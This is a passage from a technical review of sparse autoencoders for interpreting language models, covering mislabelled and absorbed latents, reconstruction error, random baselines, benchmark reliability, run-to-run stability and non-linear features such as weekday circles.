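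The basic findings held up. In layer 18, a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. More abstract latents also behaved as their labels suggested, including one for regret and sadness and another for hypothetical phrases like "would have".

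Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A latent labelled as the word "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to exposure in photography. A latent supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

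When latents had similar labels, the labels were also a poor guide to how the latents differed. Five latents in layer 18 had labels related to coffee, such as café culture or wine and coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five latents responded. The latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. The wine-and-coffee latent responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone.

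Ronge and colleagues think the coffin and Morocco cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract interpretable features, because the aim was to find concepts and these latents track letters. That seems too strong. A latent for "coff" is easy to understand, and it affected the output as a feature for those letters should. A language model also has to spell, so it should have some features for strings of letters. The latent was mislabeled, and the correct label would have been "words containing coff".

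The study shows that a label can't be trusted until it has been tested on cases chosen to break it. It doesn't measure how often labels fail, because the researchers picked examples by hand instead of drawing a representative sample. They argue that a method intended for safety should not have failures that are so easy to find. Someone who suppressed the layer-29 latent to stop a model from discussing coffee would also change how it talked about funerals, an effect they couldn't predict from the label.

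### Why a latent can miss an obvious case

The coffee latent responded to too much, but latents can also fail to respond when they should, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. Chanin and colleagues call this failure feature absorption. Their main example is a latent in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, that responds to words beginning with S. It agreed fairly well with a probe trained to detect such words, but it did not respond to the word "short".

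To see why, suppose the network has a direction s for "begins with S" and a perpendicular direction t for the word "short". The activation vector for "snake" is then s, and the vector for "short" is s + t. An SAE can represent these vectors in two ways.

| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| "Begins with S" latent reads | s | s − t |
| "Short" latent contributes | t | s + t |
| Activations of the two latents for "snake" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
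| Activations of the two latents for "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total activation for "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both versions rebuild both vectors perfectly, but the absorbed version has the smaller total, so the penalty favours it. The penalty still favours it if the decoder's columns are fixed at length 1, because the "short" latent then needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which is less than 2. The example has only two features in two dimensions, so absorption can happen without superposition.

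Chanin and colleagues checked that something like this had happened in the real SAE. A latent specific to the word "short" was active on that word. Removing it reduced the model's preference for S over the average wrong letter by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the "begins with S" direction out of that latent, which showed that the information about the first letter had moved to a latent where no one would think to look for it.

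Across many SAEs, the average rate of absorption reached about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues point out that this measure depends on thresholds set by hand and covers only the spelling task. The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by making the first part of the dictionary rebuild the activations on its own. In one comparison, it cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variation in activations.

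Absorption is a particular problem for labelling. The strongest examples of the latent for S all begin with S, so the label looks perfect, but the labelling model is never shown the words beginning with S that fail to activate the latent. A monitor that relied on a latent for some dangerous topic could fail in the same way, so an inactive latent would be weak evidence that the topic was absent.

### What the dictionaries leave out

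Even a dictionary with perfect labels would not describe everything in the activations. The SAE does not explain the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, h − ĥ, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, and each left unexplained up to 35% of the variation in the activations they studied.

Each increase in dictionary size helps less than the last. Engels and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share is 0.186 + 2.708n^−0.317 for a dictionary with n latents. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The share would never fall below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries anyone trained. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results and could not say where it came from.

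The remainder has some structure, so it matters more than random noise would. Engels and colleagues could predict its size on a given token quite well from the original activations, explaining 70 to 95% of the variation, and could also predict part of its direction. Larger dictionaries mostly failed in the same contexts as smaller ones. The remainder may include rare features that the SAE has not learned, features that follow a curve, and a dense component that a small number of latents cannot describe. Gao and colleagues found some support for a dense component when they trained SAEs on random data with no features in it. The error on that data fell much more slowly as the dictionary grew than it did on real activations.

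The unexplained remainder also affects what the model does. When Marks and colleagues built explanations of a model's behaviour from SAE latents, they kept it as a separate component. Removing it from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model.

It is hard to say how much of a model's behaviour the missing 20 or 30% accounts for, because variation in the activations is a poor measure of importance. In one SAE, Braun and colleagues found 593 latents clustered around a single direction with very high variation. Changing the activations along that direction barely affected the output after the first token. Another SAE, which they trained to preserve the model's output and later activations, had only two latents there.

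A small part of a vector's variation can also have a large effect on a model's output. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two components, one of which they built from directions that affect the words a model is likely to produce. This component typically contained 6 to 7% of a vector's variation. In a task where the model had to name members of a category, replacing it with the same component of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the other component did so in 5%. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication of this result, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test how much of the influential component an SAE recovers.

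## Are the extracted features real, and does a second run find them again?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary, so researchers test SAEs indirectly. They train SAEs on artificial data whose features they know, compare trained dictionaries with random ones, and repeat the training to see whether the same latents appear again.

### Artificial data with known features

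Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made activation vectors from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. For each vector, they switched on about 20 features at random, gave each a random strength and added them up. They trained four SAE designs on these vectors: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the number of features and roughly how many were active in each vector, which are unknown for a real model.

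In one dataset where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the other dataset, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems likely in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features therefore still captures much of what happens on a typical input, but it doesn't help someone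 looking for a rare feature.

That explanation doesn't apply to the result for equally common features, but the test was hard. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. When 20 features are active, each with a strength of about 1, their overlaps add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the readout of every other feature. Among more than 3,000 inactive features, some will read higher than 1 by chance, so a simple linear readout can't reliably identify the 20 active ones.

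*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier test, with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. About 60 features are active at a time, which reduces the noise to about 0.28. TopK and the standard SAE with a sparsity penalty both recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With about 12,000 features, the average fell to 0.37 for the standard SAE and 0.18 for TopK. The standard SAE also did better at intermediate sizes, so TopK's success in the other experiment does not make it the safest choice overall. SAEs can clearly find true features, but their success depends on how many features there are and how often they occur together, and nobody knows either number for a real model.

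### Dictionaries that are partly random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of check. They fixed part of an SAE at random starting values, trained the rest as usual, and compared its scores with those of a fully trained SAE. They built three of these baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions that the latents contribute are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each one.
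- Frozen encoder: the readout directions are random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The researchers trained these on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and scored them in four ways. The first score is the variation explained. The second, interpretability, measures how well automatic labels predict which of 100 passages activate a latent. The third, probing, measures how well the single most relevant latent can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language. The fourth, editing, tests whether swapping latent activations can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak in Paris. The table gives the results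 for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

These figures overstate how well the baselines did, because they take the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder, which did best at probing, explained only 57% of the variation and scored 0.55 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 statistical comparisons per measure across models, layers and designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variation explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing.

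The soft-frozen decoder is not entirely random, because its latents can move partway toward real features. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a real feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the latent may move to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its cosine similarity to the feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent almost certainly cannot line up fully with any given feature, but it can still learn a lot about one. This freedom does not fully explain the decoder's scores, though. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which permits a similarity of only about 0.31 to the feature, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

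One of the baselines for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variation, and its latents classified texts no better than guessing. Yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an SAE that changes nothing presumably gets about half the maximum score. We can therefore conclude very little from a near-tie in editing scores on that model.

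These results could mean either that trained latents are no more real than random directions, or that the measures don't distinguish between them. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second reading and present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment on SAEs themselves.

### Plausible labels from an untrained network

Labels are an especially weak test of whether features are real. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT produce convincing patterns, and SAEs can even find plausible latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights and also found that the latents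 could get high interpretability scores.

The labels may still be accurate. A network with random weights gives different words different activations, so a latent can track a real property of the text. But that property comes from the input, so the label is not evidence that training taught the network to represent it.

### Can the benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random choices, to measure how much the score varies. On the single-latent probing test, two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs rather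 than comparing single scores. For interpretability the threshold was about 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 may well be real.

Two tests failed more basic checks. Both delete the latents most closely linked to one concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example because all the doctors in its training examples were men. It measures how much deleting the latents for gender reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact. When the tests deleted 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, when they should have risen.

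Chanin also ran versions of some tests on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The test for spurious correlations, at its usual setting, ranked a perfect dictionary made from the true features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing scores did rise with the true quality of the dictionary, but they soon neared their maximum. Almost every trained SAE could classify a single known feature with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

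A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable, but it still had trouble separating similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions. A near-tie on tests like these is therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good, which supports the second reading of the random baselines.

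### A task on which random directions do worse

A test that depends on specific latents gives a much clearer result. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to match entries in one formal system with their counterparts in another. The tasks included matching a theorem in the proof checker Lean 4 with the same theorem in another checker, Metamath, and matching the category "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another.

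Their method runs each entry through a language model and uses an SAE to convert the model's activations into latent activations. It then multiplies each latent's activation by log(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of entries and n is the number that activate the latent, or by zero if the logarithm is negative. A latent activated by 999 of 1,000 entries gets a weight of 0, and one activated by nine gets about 4.6. The method picks the candidate whose weighted latent activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of the original entry. In the railway example, two latents for railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity.

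Yang and colleagues compared the trained SAE to a random dictionary with the same size, sparsity and rarity weighting. The trained SAE did better on every task. They scored most tasks by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a method that always ranks it first scores 1. On the Lean 4 to Metamath task, the trained SAE scored 0.66 and the random dictionary 0.15. On the Lean 4 to Isabelle task, where the notation is similar, they scored 0.96 and 0.87.

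These results are hard to explain if trained latents are no better than random directions. But they depended on the rarity weighting. Without it, the trained dictionary scored lower than the weighted random one in five of 14 comparisons. The useful information therefore seems to be in latents that respond to few things, while latents that respond to nearly everything obscure it. The study doesn't test whether another SAE would find the same latents, since any dictionary with sufficiently specific entries might produce similar results.

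### What changes when the starting weights change

If latents reflect the structure of the model, most of them should reappear when someone retrains the SAE. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. According to Chanin, they found that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurred across runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, in the same order, with 16,384 latents each. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if some latent in that run had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, an angle of no more than about 45 degrees. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%).

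Stable and unstable latents differed in content. Among automatically written labels, 39% of those for unstable latents mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Unstable latents were also active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

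Recurrence, unlike labels, also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from the random version. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the random version, the share of stable latents collapsed. A latent that recurs across runs is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a latent with a good label. It is not proof, because every run uses the same method and can produce the same error. For example, the sparsity penalty favors feature absorption in every run, so a latent that fails to respond to "short" could still recur every time.

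Longer training did not remove the unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. In standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable and 76 to 81% were stable. But these SAEs explained less of the variation than TopK SAEs did (83 to 86%, compared with 89%).

### The same region with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same part of activation space. Suppose a network has three features in one plane, at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. If only the features at 0 and 60 degrees are active, each with strength 1, their sum points at 30 degrees and has length √3, or about 1.73. An SAE can rebuild this vector with two latents whose activations total 2, or with one latent at 30 degrees and an activation of 1.73. The second description is sparser,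 but it is wrong because the 30-degree feature isn't active. When many features lie in one plane, there are many such alternatives, and the starting weights can determine which one an SAE learns.

To test whether this can produce unstable latents, the researchers created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread through the whole space and the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. Different runs agreed much better on the plane, though, than on the directions within it.

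In GPT-2, the unstable latents spanned about 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as its own. Two regions this large would overlap substantially by chance. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one run worked about as well in another, which suggests that the unstable latents do lie in the same region across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

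Researchers have also pooled latents from several runs and used the ones that recurred most often to initialize new SAEs. After brief extra training, these SAEs explained nearly as much of the variation as ordinary ones. Combining several runs can therefore produce a more repeatable dictionary, though some of the chosen latents became less stable during the extra training.

### More data, or a slower method

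Adding training data keeps changing which latents an SAE learns long after most test scores have stopped changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

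| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | Standard SAE: same partner | Standard SAE: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, when only 2.2% of BatchTopK latents were shared. Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. In one pair with middling similarity, the first latent's label was about medical topics such as cancer, and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code.

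It is hard to say how far 28.9% is from the best possible result. Paulo and Belrose used a similar standard and found about 30% agreement between SAEs that differed only in their seeds, so agreement between even two full-sized runs might not be much higher. Gerasimov and colleagues found much more agreement partly because they compared only decoder directions. Pairing latents one to one hardly changed their results.

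Shared starting weights may account for some of the agreement that Ghosh and colleagues found. In two of their three published examples, the paired latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, most decoder directions were still close to their starting points, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end. Two SAEs with the same starting weights could therefore resemble each other partly because neither has moved far from those weights.

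Choi and colleagues tried to make the results more repeatable with a method called ConSDL. It replaces the encoder with a separate search, for each input, for a good sparse combination of latents, then readjusts their strengths to undo the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings that Choi and colleagues tried, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. On activations from four real models, its dictionaries agreed across runs 17.6% better than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% better than the best of them. Agreement between latent activations improved by 13.3% over the best design. The gains were smaller on real models than on the artificial data, which always satisfied the assumption that activations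 are sparse sums of directions. The four models were also small, and ConSDL takes longer to train.

In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions. But agreement can be misleading. When the researchers left out the step that keeps latents apart, agreement on one image model rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates of others.

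### Latents that split in larger dictionaries

Even perfect repeatability would not settle how large an SAE's dictionary should be. In a larger dictionary, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Choi and colleagues found a latent for golden retrievers in a ConSDL dictionary for an image model. In a dictionary four times as large, six latents corresponded to it, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies.

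The reward for sparsity can produce this pattern much as it produces absorption. Suppose g is a direction for retrievers, and u and v are directions for details such as puppies and tails. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If an SAE has room for a latent that points along g + u, that latent alone can represent a picture of a retriever puppy with less total activation than separate retriever and puppy latents would need. Another latent along g + v can do the same for a picture of a retriever's tail, and the general retriever latent is then no longer needed.

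In this example, each specific latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the general one and 0.5 to the other specific one. For the retriever latents, Choi and colleagues measured corresponding similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 and about 0.5. We would expect these values if each specific latent combined a shared retriever component with an equally large component of its own.

An ordinary TopK SAE and a standard SAE kept almost the same retriever latent in the larger dictionary, with similarities of 0.98 and 0.99. Splitting therefore depends on the method as well as the size of the dictionary. Golden retrievers and golden retriever puppies are both sensible categories, so neither result is an error. But a researcher who counts features or reports that a model has "a retriever feature" will get different answers from the two dictionaries.

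According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, Leask and colleagues concluded from this kind of evidence in 2025 that latents are not canonical units of analysis, because they change with dictionary size and researchers can merge them across dictionaries. A canonical unit would be one that researchers find whatever dictionary size they choose, just as chemists who start from different compounds of iron all arrive at the same element. No one has found a dictionary size that gives such units. A large and a small dictionary can still both reflect real structure at different levels of detail, so latents aren't necessarily arbitrary.

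### When is there only one answer?

A set of features is identifiable if it is the only set that fits the data, ignoring the order in which the features are listed. The theory is simplest when we already know the features' directions and only have to work out which features are active. Choi and colleagues explain that this problem has a unique answer if few enough features are active at once and their directions are distinct enough. A classical version of the condition requires fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions.

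In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, the size of the overlap is 0.5, so the condition guarantees a unique answer only when one feature is active. The same limit applies to the 3,200 random directions of Korznikov and colleagues, whose largest overlap is also about 0.5, but they used 20 active features. TopK still recovered nearly all of the equally common features, because the guarantee has to cover the worst combination of features and most combinations are easier. Features may therefore still be recoverable when the condition fails.

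The task is harder when the directions are unknown as well. The available guarantees require many observations and a starting point close to the true dictionary, and choosing such a starting point requires already knowing roughly what that dictionary is. Korznikov and colleagues add that finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in the worst case.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows, if four conditions hold:

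1. Both SAEs have the same design and minimise the same loss.
2. With enough data, the measured loss approaches the true average loss.
3. Training comes close to the lowest loss possible.
4. Every dictionary that reaches the lowest loss contains the same features, in some order.

More data and computing power can help meet the second and third conditions, but not the fourth, which the theorem assumes. If two different dictionaries have equally low loss, more data will not show which is right. Even if a single dictionary has the lowest loss, it could be wrong, because absorption and splitting can lower the loss by merging features that the network keeps separate.

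If two runs find the same subspace but different directions within it, some results still hold for both. For example, the effect of deleting the whole subspace doesn't depend on which directions an SAE finds inside it, just as the distance between two towns doesn't depend on whether a map's axes run north and east or at some other angle.

A shared subspace could thus count as a coarse decomposition, as long as researchers make claims about the subspace and not about individual latents. But the reductionist programme requires parts that people can interpret and manipulate one at a time, and a subspace with hundreds of dimensions is not such a part. Korznikov and colleagues similarly note that the main uses of SAEs depend on labelling and steering individual latents. Going by Gerasimov and colleagues' figures, about half of the latents in a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 are repeatable enough for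 this, and that half accounts for most of the reconstruction. Before basing an argument on a particular latent, researchers can check whether it is in the repeatable half by training the SAE a few more times.

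## Is a feature one direction with the same meaning in every context?

A latent that reappears every time someone retrains an SAE could still be the wrong kind of object, because SAEs assume that features are directions that add up. The assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, which makes four claims that can fail separately:

1. Each concept has one direction, φ.
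2. The length along that direction, α, is the strength of the concept.
3. Concepts combine by addition.
4. Each φ stays the same in every context.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known challenge to the first claim involves the days of the week, which repeat and so fit on a circle. If we number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, we can put day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart. "Three days later" is a rotation of three steps, or about 154 degrees, from any starting day, so it takes Monday to Thursday and Saturday to Tuesday. If the days lay along a straight line, the same calculation would need a special rule for the end of the week.

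A circle needs two directions, one for each coordinate, and neither direction represents a concept by itself. For example, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The activation vector is still a sum, so the claim about addition holds.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multi-dimensional features. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into simpler ones. For example, a feature for latitude and longitude can be split because the two can vary independently, and so can one for dog breeds, because each breed could have its own direction, with only one active at a time.

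The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to represent a circle with many latents that each cover part of it, rather than with two latents, one per coordinate. The researchers therefore grouped latents that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score meant to identify features that can't be split. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret and do not know why.

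The researchers then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. The researchers then took the activation vector at the word for the starting day, replaced its point on the circle with the point for another day, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day.

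Edits in the plane that the SAE found also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, they put the new answer an average of 2.01 points ahead of the old one, compared with 2.58 for edits in a plane fitted directly to the questions. When the researchers reused both planes in layer 6, edits in the SAE's plane still put the new answer 2.32 points ahead, but edits in the fitted plane no longer put it ahead.

These edits are good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add days by rotating it. A model that converted the day to an ordinary number before adding would respond to the edits the same way, and Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B does convert months to numbers. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. The evidence for the weekday circle goes well beyond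 showing presence, but it doesn't yet explain the computation.

### A ring or seven separate points?

More simply, each day on the circle could be an ordinary feature with its own direction, since seven arrows can share a plane, just as three did in the earlier example of superposition. A point between the Monday and Tuesday arrows should mean something, such as late on Monday, if the circle is one continuous feature, but it need not mean anything if the days are seven separate features.

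Engels and colleagues had some evidence for a continuous circle. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than plain "Monday" did, and "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by combining each day with 22 clock times. The time moved the day around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the day about as far.

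They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction that separates early from late times changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. The model therefore represents the time of day along a separate direction, nearly perpendicular to the circle, as the linear hypothesis predicts.

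Another possibility was that the gaps represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the sentences became less certain, the activation vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one of the two days' directions. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence gave one day as certain. This fits the claim that length represents strength, if strength means confidence.

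Finally, they measured how much a small change in an early layer affected a late one. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger in between, so moving steadily around the circle changed the model's behaviour in steps. This evidence is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses. Part of the pattern also came from the model's output scores for the names of the days.

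Weekdays are also an easy case for separate features, since there are only seven and each has a name. The result doesn't rule out a continuous shape for something like colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.

### Storing a sequence by size

In some recurrent networks, the length of a vector doesn't indicate the strength of a feature at all. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) trained such networks to repeat a sequence and found that the smallest ones stored the item at each position at a different scale rather than in a different direction.

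A network can store several items in a single number by giving each a different scale. Suppose each item is +1 or −1, and the network multiplies the first by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results. The sequence +1, −1, +1 becomes 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. This is positive, so the first item was +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second was −1. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third was +1. The second item can't be found by looking for its direction, because all three items lie on the same line.

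Larger networks in the same study did use directions. The experiment refutes the claim that neural networks always represent concepts as directions, but it may be weak evidence about large language models, which have thousands of dimensions and less need to save space.

### Counting characters along a curve

To break lines at a fixed width, a language model must keep track of how many characters the current line contains, because it receives tokens, not an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions.

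Representing the character count on a curve can let a linear readout be highest at any chosen count. If the count were the length along one direction, a linear readout could only rise or fall with it, so it could be highest at the smallest or largest count but never at one in between, such as 40. On a circle, the readout for position j is cos(c(i − j)) at position i, where c is the angle between neighbouring positions. This is highest when i equals j, so every position can have its own readout.

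The sparse dictionary split the curve into features, each active over part of the range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. These features are interpretable, and a researcher can use them to tell roughly how far along the line the model is. But a list of the features leaves out their order along the curve, which matters to the calculation.

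According to the geometric account of Gurnee and colleagues, the model adds up token lengths to get the character count, and attention heads then "twist" the curves to estimate how much room is left on the line. In a simplified picture, the model represents the current count i and the line width w on the same kind of circle. If a head rotates the count by r positions and compares it with the width, the result is cos(c(i + r − w)), which is highest when r = w − i. A head with r = 8 would respond most strongly when a line of 80 characters already has 72.

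Someone could describe the same comparison with latents alone. But if there were ten latents for the count and ten for the width, the description might need up to 100 separate connections, while the rotation needs one angle. The SAE's description is correct but breaks one simple operation into many pieces. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which adapts the task for open models, reports that automatic labels can misdescribe latents that track position. It also finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

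The count is better evidence for a curved feature than the weekdays are, because it has many possible values in a natural order and the model calculates with distances between them.

### Does context move a feature or change it?

Even a feature with the right shape is a useful building block only if it works the same way in different texts. Gupta and colleagues tested this for days of the week with 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. The vectors for any one day were widely scattered. Their typical distance from that day's average was 0.65 times the radius of the circle, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

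The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. The seven vectors mostly moved together from one excerpt to the next and kept their arrangement. Subtracting their average in each excerpt reduced the scatter to 0.23. Measured by squared distance, the shared shift accounts for about seven-eighths of the scatter.

This supports the claim about addition, because if the context and the day each contribute a vector, changing the context should move all seven days by the same amount. With this shift, a classifier with a fixed cut-off could also misidentify the day in an unusual text, even though the differences between days have hardly changed.

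Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the latents active on an ordinary noun stay active when adjectives are added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if concepts simply add up, the latents active on "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel" should include all those active in "This is a shovel", plus some for yellow. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, typically 20 to 60% of the original latents switched off, and more adjectives switched off more latents.

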